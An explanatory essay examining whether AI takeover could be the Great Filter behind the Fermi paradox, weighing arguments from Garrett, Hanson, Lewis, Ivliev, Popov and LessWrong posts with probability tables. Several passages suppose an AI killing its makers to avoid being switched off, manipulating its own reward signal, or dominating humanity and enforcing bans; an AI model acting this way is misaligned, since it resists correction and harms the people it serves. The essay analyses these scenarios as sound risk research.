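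### Regulation that others may have tried

Garrett recommended agreeing on strict international regulation of AI as soon as possible and putting more effort into settling other planets. He called regulation "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", because countries have different priorities, some will bend the rules, researchers all over the world work on AI, and the technology will probably change faster than the law.

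Shulman's objection to precautions against a future filter applies here too. If Garrett is right, some of his 100 million civilisations have probably tried strict regulation, and none went on to fill the Galaxy. Strict regulation therefore looks most promising if AI is dangerous but Garrett is wrong that it explains the empty sky.

Centauri Dreams disputed his claim that all technical civilisations will probably misjudge AI, arguing that we know of only one civilisation and can hardly guess how others think. The article still took the danger seriously, and treated a healthy space programme as insurance. It also made a more serious objection, that the limit of 100 to 200 years may apply only to the biological civilisation. If machines replaced it, our searches should be able to find the machines.

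### Why a hostile AI should be visible

Hanson had made this objection long before Garrett wrote. Discussing what might stop civilisations from using the resources around them, he wrote that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post, developed the remark into an argument. UFAI means unfriendly AI, whose goals conflict with human flourishing. If such an AI destroyed its makers and then spread to other stars, one expanding civilisation would have replaced another potential one, and we would still see rebuilt stars or galaxies from a distance.

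People who worry about AI did not necessarily disagree with the objection. One commenter wrote that the standard view at the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the danger from AI, had always been that unfriendly AI makes the empty sky harder to explain. The post also used the objection to argue for a lower estimate of AI risk, an argument the next section examines.

Machines would probably expand more easily than their makers. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) estimates that they would spread orders of magnitude faster. Garrett agreed that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and might spread throughout the Galaxy, even over long journeys in harsh conditions. He then took the fact that we see no civilisations spanning many stars as support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. But this is the observation that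 AI was supposed to explain, so it can't also be the evidence that the machines die out.

The objection is clearer with numbers. Let d be the share of civilisations that AI destroys, m the share of those AIs that go on to expand visibly, and s the share of the remaining civilisations that do. The chance q that a civilisation at our stage leads to visible expansion is then

q = d × m + (1 − d) × s.

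The table applies this to Garrett's 100 million civilisations, on the assumption that half of those that AI doesn't destroy eventually expand.

| Civilisations that AI destroys | AIs that then expand | Expanding civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | half | 50 million |
| 999,999 in a million | half | 50 million |
| 999,999 in a million | one in a million | 150 |
| 999,999 in a million | none | 50 |

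If AI is deadlier, fewer biological civilisations expand, but the total number of expanding civilisations, biological or machine, hardly changes unless the machines don't expand either. AI can be the Great Filter only if it destroys almost every civilisation and then almost never expands itself.

Some commenters on the LessWrong post suggested that the machines might expand too fast for us to see them coming, like the grabby civilisations of Hanson and colleagues. But this doesn't explain why they haven't arrived already. If one new civilisation arose per century, the Galaxy would have produced about a thousand in the 100,000 years that light takes to cross it, and millions before that. Fast machines could easily have failed to reach us by now only if civilisations are rare, in which case much of the filter is behind us.

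*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* suggests instead that the machines would ignore us or study us, because we are neither a threat nor a resource. That might explain why they have left us alone, but not why they have not used the Sun's energy or the asteroids.

Expanding AIs might also be inconspicuous. Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts that intelligent machines would send out small probes and use little energy. In his example, each probe builds only two or three more from local materials, under strict controls, which produces between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Surveys of starlight would miss them, so Hanson was too quick to say that a hostile AI should be visible. But if even one old civilisation had done this within reach of us, Ivliev would expect to find probes or other traces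 in the Solar System or around nearby stars. Few people have looked for such objects, but quiet machines would explain the empty sky only if every expanding AI were equally inconspicuous.

### Weapons that leave no successor

The first stage of Garrett's argument is that AI could help to destroy a civilisation without being able to replace it. This avoids the visibility objection, because a program that selects missile targets need not be able to run a mine or build a spacecraft.

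War may not meet Bostrom's condition that the disaster must leave almost no exceptions. Some species may have had a single government by the time they built AI, with no rivals to fight. Others may never have built enough weapons to kill everyone. Even after a terrible war, a few survivors could start again.

An engineered disease is a better candidate than a war because a single person could start one. In Sotos's model, the danger depends on how many people can end civilisation, and an AI that helped people design pathogens would increase that number. The risk would have to be about 9 per cent every year for only one in 100 million civilisations to last 200 years. As with Sotos's own figures, many civilisations would survive if even a small share were safer. AI might also shorten the dangerous period by helping people detect new diseases or leave the planet sooner, so to be the Great Filter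 it would have to make attacks far easier without ever making defence or escape easy enough.

### An AI that fails with its industry

An AI that killed its makers might survive them only briefly. Data centres need electricity and spare parts, and the factories that make computer chips depend on mines, refineries and many other factories. If an AI killed everyone before robots could keep all of this running, its hardware would gradually break down.

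Garrett found it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would still need its makers. But however intelligent it was, it could hardly do without human labour until robots could do the same work. An AI that killed its makers before then would face the same problem as a colony too small to support an industrial economy.

Ivliev calls the stage at which machines no longer face this problem "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry". At that stage, AI and robots can design, build, repair and launch equipment away from the home planet without constant help from living beings. He guessed that humanity is roughly 50 to 200 years from this stage and suggested that the filter may lie before it. AI could be the cause if it can usually kill everyone before it can maintain itself.

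This is the most plausible way for AI to leave an empty planet behind, but it is hard to see why it would happen almost every time. An AI capable of careful planning would realise that it needed its makers and would wait. The disaster would have to come from a powerful AI that made bad mistakes, or from people who used one recklessly. A commenter on Craig Walton's *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, another LessWrong post, offered one such scenario as pure speculation. Every civilisation first builds something like today's language models, which learn enough from their makers to destroy them but still invent false information in unfamiliar situations. Eventually one such error destroys the models too. This scenario requires every AI to make a fatal error before it can correct its faults, and the disaster to leave no group of people able to rebuild.

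Walton, an Earth scientist, argued that any filter ahead of us must end both humanity and its machines before either leaves the Earth. He thought that humanity is now close to the most interconnected it will ever be, because information and weapons can cross the planet quickly but would take much longer to reach distant settlements in space. This is a reason to think that the danger is unusually high now, but not that it is nearly always fatal. Walton himself preferred the explanation that intelligence is rare and that we are the first in the Galaxy to come this far.

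### An AI with no wish to expand

Machines could also last for billions of years and stay where they are. In Scientific American, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested that intelligent machines may be the usual successors to biological species, whose brains have chemical and metabolic limits. They argued that these machines need not be aggressive or expansionist, because they would not develop through natural selection, which favoured both traits in living things.

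Walton thought it contrived to suppose that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then lose all interest in expansion. But an AI might kill its makers only to stop them from switching it off. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gave the example of wireheading, in which an AI manipulates its own reward signal instead of acting in the world. Such an AI might have no use for other stars, though it could still have reason to keep backup hardware far away in case its own was damaged. For the sky to stay empty, nearly all AIs would also have to lack interest in expansion.

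Walton also argued that an AI could avoid natural selection only if it never expanded. Copies in distant settlements would gradually diverge, because light takes so long to travel between them and because they would have to adapt to local materials and energy sources. The lineages that copied themselves most successfully would then become the most common. This gives an AI a reason to stay at home, since copies it can't supervise might eventually become rivals. But if even a few AIs left anyway, selection would favour expansion among their descendants.

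*exponential solitude*, another post on LessWrong, gives a different reason to stay at home. If a civilisation develops faster and faster, anyone who leaves will fall far behind those who stay, so expansion is "self-sabotage". A reader replied with an equally convincing story in which immortal emperors suppress progress to protect their power, and a few rebels escape with some of the technology. Falling behind also matters only to those who make the journey, so a civilisation could keep developing at home and send out probes that did not need to keep up.

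In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed a version of the claim in which AI could keep civilisations from settling the Galaxy without killing anyone. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations become so complex that they leave more and more of their strategic decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI may see no good reason to do it. Universe Today also reports his view that a truly rational AI would reject human motives for space travel.

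Popov's proposal avoids Walton's objection, because an AI that keeps its civilisation at home need not be aggressive. It might also apply to every civilisation, since very different species could all hand their decisions to AIs that reason in the same way. AI would still be a future filter, but the people would survive, perhaps very comfortably, so the empty sky would not be a warning of extinction.

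Ivliev accepts that AI might reject grand projects undertaken for prestige, but he denies that it would always reject expansion, because what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wants its civilisation to survive has a reason to keep a backup around another star. He considers a backup worthwhile if

chance of a catastrophe at home × value of surviving it > cost of the backup.

Sending probes to other stars could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as the world now uses in two and a half seconds. Sending one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years would take less energy than the world uses in seven hours, spread over 10,000 years in Ivliev's example. This leaves out the energy needed to build the probes and slow them down, but even a hundred times as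 much would be trivial for an advanced civilisation.

Ivliev's comparison also leaves out the danger that a backup might turn against its makers. An AI that feared this enough could decide not to send any. But it could also send probes that couldn't copy themselves, and not every AI would judge the danger in the same way. Popov's explanation therefore works only if AIs agree on both the value of survival and the risks of expansion, and rationality alone doesn't guarantee agreement on either.

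A single early AI could impose the same restraint on everyone else, much like the probes that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined. One reader of Centauri Dreams wondered whether a superintelligence that had outlived its makers would exterminate any civilisation about to create another. Nothing has stopped us from building AI so far, but a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that such a limit might apply only later, so that species could develop as far as ours but not colonise galaxies. Regulating our own AI would not remove a limit imposed by someone else's.

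## The claim that the empty sky makes AI takeover less likely

If a hostile AI spreading through space would be visible, it might be reassuring that we see none, since this may mean that AI seldom takes control from its makers. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, argued that two common beliefs are in tension, namely that the filter lies ahead of us and that AI is the main danger. The more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should blame AI for it, because the many civilisations that failed did not leave expanding machines behind. Conversely, anyone who thinks AI is the main danger should also think that most of the filter is behind us, since otherwise some of those civilisations would have built an AI that we could see.

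Lewis concluded that we should attribute a smaller share of total existential risk to AI. This does not necessarily make us safer, because if many civilisations reached our stage and all failed quietly, something other than an expanding AI stopped them, and we might face the same thing. Lewis also conceded that a planet might have only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, which might then have one chance in ten of developing superintelligence safely. In that case, AI would be extremely dangerous and the sky would still be empty.

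### An early filter or a hard technology

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a short LessWrong post from 2014, uses the same idea to argue that the filter is behind us unless AI is hard to build. It assumes that an AI could easily colonise the universe once built, so whatever stops civilisations must stop them before they build one. If AI is easy to build, we are nearly there ourselves, which leaves little room for a filter between us and AI. A filter ahead of us would therefore mean that AI is hard enough to build that something else stops nearly everyone first.

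One reader suggested that AI might be only 50 years away, and that civilisations might usually destroy themselves just before developing it. Another replied that different civilisations would develop technologies in different orders, so the suggestion works only if the fatal technology nearly always comes immediately before superintelligence.

AI looks much easier to build now than it did in 2014. But the AI in the dilemma must be able to build an industry around another star. Sergey Ivliev notes in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that we have no system that can repair or copy itself away from Earth without regular supplies.

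Neither side of the dilemma implies that AI is safe. If the filter is early, AI could destroy most of the few civilisations that ever build it. If AI is hard to build, it could still be deadly to any civilisation that eventually succeeds.

### The argument from being typical

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, draws a more comforting conclusion from two rules of thumb. The first is that humanity is not special, so whatever can happen here has probably happened in many other places. The second is that steady trends usually continue. If AI keeps improving, takes over the Earth and goes on growing, it will eventually do something visible from far away, such as making a star dim or disappear. This should have happened many times elsewhere, but we have never seen it. The author infers that either we are unique or the trend stops before AI gets that far.

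The post estimates that our energy use would have to grow by three to thirteen powers of ten to be visible across interstellar distances. It has grown by about seven so far, and the author expects it to hit some unknown limit within the next five to seven powers of ten. The limit might be self-destruction, but the author thinks it is unlikely to be an AI that uses up ever more resources, since we would see the results. The post concludes that we have many good reasons to worry about the Great Filter but none to worry about the usual AI scenario.

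A reader called the post's argument cherry-picked because it uses the absence of expanding AIs as evidence that AI takeover is rare, but ignores the equally obvious absence of civilisations that survived AI and then expanded. The reader offered a mirror-image argument that surely some civilisations wanted to reach us and none did, so they probably died, perhaps because of AI, and we should be more afraid of it. The reader considered both arguments unsound, because the silence is better evidence that other star systems are not like ours, and gave the original a weight of "zero".

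The author answered that if we alone have passed the filter, we are very unusual, and that needs explaining. But any civilisation that has passed a rare filter will find that it is unusual, however improbable its success was. If we are the only civilisation at our stage, we are also typical of civilisations at our stage, so we can't use typicality to infer how many others there are.

The proposed limit also does little to protect us. If it is 100,000 times our present energy use, an AI could take over the Earth with far less energy than that. Another reader pointed out that even if something eventually limits any future that starts on Earth, we would still rather spend that future alive and in control. The author thought it improbable that an AI would take over the Earth and then happen to stop growing. But the author already assumes that something stops everyone from growing, and it could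 stop an AI after a takeover as easily as before one.

Other readers questioned whether we would notice an alien AI. One compared us to squirrels who expect a superintelligence to hoard astronomical quantities of nuts, and pointed out that our best catalogue includes only about 1 per cent of the Milky Way's stars. The author replied that a star inside a Dyson swarm would still give off nearly all its energy as heat, but accepted that quiet AIs were possible.

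### How likely silence is in four cases

The central weakness is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that either 100 other civilisations have reached our stage close enough and early enough for us to have seen them expand, or the expected number is only 0.01. Suppose also that AI takes over either one civilisation in two or one in 100, and that every AI that takes over expands visibly. The chance of silence is then about

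e^(−number of other civilisations × share that lead to visible expansion).

The result also depends on how often civilisations expand when AI does not take them over. The last two columns show the extremes, in which they never expand or always do.

| Other civilisations at our stage | How often AI takes over | Chance of silence if survivors never expand | Chance of silence if survivors always expand |
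|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 37 per cent | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 99.5 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 99.99 per cent | 99 per cent |

If civilisations are rare, an empty sky is almost certain whether AI usually takes over or rarely does, so we can learn almost nothing about takeover from it. If civilisations are common and survivors stay at home, an empty sky is overwhelming evidence against frequent takeover.

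Someone who is undecided on both questions, and gives each of the four cases a 25 per cent probability, should lower their probability of frequent takeover only slightly. If survivors never expand, the silence lowers it from 50 to 42 per cent. The silence mainly raises the probability that civilisations are rare, from 50 to 84 per cent.

If surviving civilisations always expand, the empty sky doesn't change the probability that AI takeover is frequent, even for someone certain that civilisations are common. An AI that served its makers could build probes for them, so its expansion would be just as visible as a hostile AI's. Yudkowsky (2023), who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called the Fermi paradox "orthogonal to AI issues" because either evolved creatures or superintelligences could build fast probes, and their absence needs explaining in both cases.

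A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, reached a similar conclusion in *IABIED and The Fermi Paradox*. As the reader understood the book, humanity will eventually build a superintelligence unless some other disaster happens first, and either the superintelligence or humanity will want to spread as far as possible. Since nobody else has done so, the reader inferred that our past must include at least one giant bottleneck.

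Assuming more civilisations makes the argument stronger but less believable. If the Galaxy had produced the 100 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply, and every AI that took over expanded visibly, takeover would have to happen in fewer than about one civilisation in 30 million. It is much easier to believe that there were never 100 million civilisations than that so many different species all handled a dangerous technology so well.

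A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* similarly argued that it would be much less surprising if fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produced intelligent life than if fewer than one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ avoided destroying itself. Without SIA, the commenter concluded, the empty sky should mostly change our view of the past. In the example, SIA would favour common civilisations by 10,000 to one. The probability of frequent takeover would then fall to about 0.03 per cent if survivors never expand, unless we are living in a simulation.

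### If machines can't travel either

All these calculations assume that machines can travel between stars. If they can't, the sky will look the same whatever AI does to its makers. Even if AIs took over every planet that built them, each would remain around a single star, where we would probably not notice it.

The next table adds this possibility to the example and assumes that survivors never expand, which is the assumption most favourable to the argument. It shows the probability of the hypothesis that AI takes over half of all civilisations, which was 50 per cent before taking the empty sky into account.

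| Chance that machines can't spread between stars | If 100 other civilisations have reached our stage | If 100 and 0.01 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 42 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 42 |
| 10 per cent | 19 | 43 |
| 50 per cent | 42 | 47 |
| 100 per cent | 50 | 50 |

For someone certain that civilisations are common, a 10 per cent chance that machines can't spread between stars raises the probability of frequent takeover from almost nothing to 19 per cent. If they ruled out that possibility, they could believe in frequent takeover only by also believing that the silence was an astronomically unlikely coincidence. Doubt about travel makes much less difference to someone undecided about how common civilisations are, because rarity can already explain the silence.

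One reader of the 2014 post said that this is why the word "easily" in the post needs unusually strong support. Normally we can rely on our best guess about what a future AI could do. But if there is a Great Filter, something surprising is true, so we should consider unlikely explanations, including that we have misunderstood astrophysics.

### AI-run industry in space

Progress in AI makes the hard travel hypothesis less credible, at least for machines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that self-replicating probes need AI to work. So a civilisation can't avoid the dangers of AI by sending out such probes first. The paper also argues that a filter that acts only after a civilisation has developed these probes can't explain the Fermi paradox, because the probes could continue without their makers.

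Ivliev argues that AI strengthens the paradox, because machines avoid most of the problems of a living crew. A probe can spend most of the trip switched off, and many probes can fail as long as their makers launch enough. Probes might not even have to copy themselves completely. They could repair themselves, salvage broken equipment and make some parts from local materials, while more developed outposts occasionally launched new probes.

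These proposals address two of the main difficulties of interstellar travel: keeping a machine working for centuries and building an industry at the destination. AI does not make fuel lighter or remove dust, though slower probes need less fuel and suffer less damage from dust. The main weakness of the proposals is still the difficulty of building the industry, especially with a probe as small as Ivliev's, which weighs 10 kilograms.

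Companies are trying to build some of the components. Ivliev recounts that in March 2026, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a factory in Texas intended to produce enough AI chips each year to use a terawatt of power. That is about fifty times the world's output of such chips at the time, and the companies want to send roughly 80 per cent of them into orbit. Ivliev treats these figures as ambitions rather than predictions, and launching chips made on Earth is still a long way from having an industry that can do without the Earth.

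If such an industry is possible, Ivliev gives four possible explanations for why we have found no old probes: no civilisation close enough to reach us ever developed one, such civilisations spread very thinly, their probes are here and we have missed them, or all of them choose not to send any. He prefers the first because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to hide or to agree. He then suggests that the main filter "may not be interstellar distance itself" but the difficulty of controlling AI, governing powerful technologies and building industry away from the home planet.

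Lewis found the same silence reassuring about AI, while Ivliev treats it partly as a warning, because they are concerned with different disasters. An AI that took over after machines could maintain themselves in space would probably expand, so the fact that we see no such AI is some evidence against that kind of takeover. We would see nothing, however, if an AI wrecked its civilisation before then. Ivliev acknowledges that the silence would be explained equally well if life or intelligence were very rare as by his preferred explanation, so the silence alone gives no particular reason to suspect AI.

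### Silence as evidence for an AI that stays in control

*The Fermi paradox implies domination*, another LessWrong post from 2026, uses the empty sky to argue that AI will probably dominate its makers. It says civilisations are unlikely to restrain themselves for millions of years, so something must force them to stay small. According to the post, a powerful AI could do this by persuading everyone, by killing everyone and then limiting itself, or by forbidding expansion and enforcing the ban. The author thinks enforcement is most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everybody forever, and an AI willing to kill its makers would also need a reason to stay small.

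The author argues that if AIs did not dominate, we would need one explanation for why biological civilisations are silent and another for why their AIs are. A dominant AI could explain both silences. The author concludes that people who hope to build AI that leaves humans free to pursue their own ambitions should bear a heavy burden of proof.

A reader replied that we don't see large AI civilisations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question. The proposal also works only if nearly all dominant AIs dislike expansion. A dominant AI that wanted more energy could enforce its wishes just as effectively, and we would see the result. Like the argument from typicality, the proposal assumes that many civilisations have reached our stage. The author accepts that we might be the first but finds this harder to defend than the claim that we are early. Because the origin of life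 is so uncertain, the claim that we are first is easier to defend than the author allows.

### The sky and the laboratory

People who find the silence informative about AI usually have independent reasons to think that civilisations like ours are common. Those who give it no weight think either that civilisations are rare or that safe and hostile AIs would be equally visible. In the example where someone is undecided between common and rare civilisations, and machines can travel, the silence multiplies the odds of frequent takeover by 0.73 if survivors never expand, and leaves them unchanged if survivors always do. A laboratory result twice as likely in a world of frequent takeovers would outweigh even the 0.73 effect, raising the probability of frequent takeover from 42 to 59 per cent.

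Researchers can also test AI systems directly, for example to see whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it cheats on a task when it could get away with it. Such tests don't measure the chance of a takeover, and a system could behave well in a laboratory and badly elsewhere. But they examine the systems people are building, and researchers can repeat them after changing the training or safeguards. The empty sky provides the same evidence whichever system a company releases. At most, it can slightly lower our initial estimate of the chance of a takeover, and only for the kind that ends in visible expansion.
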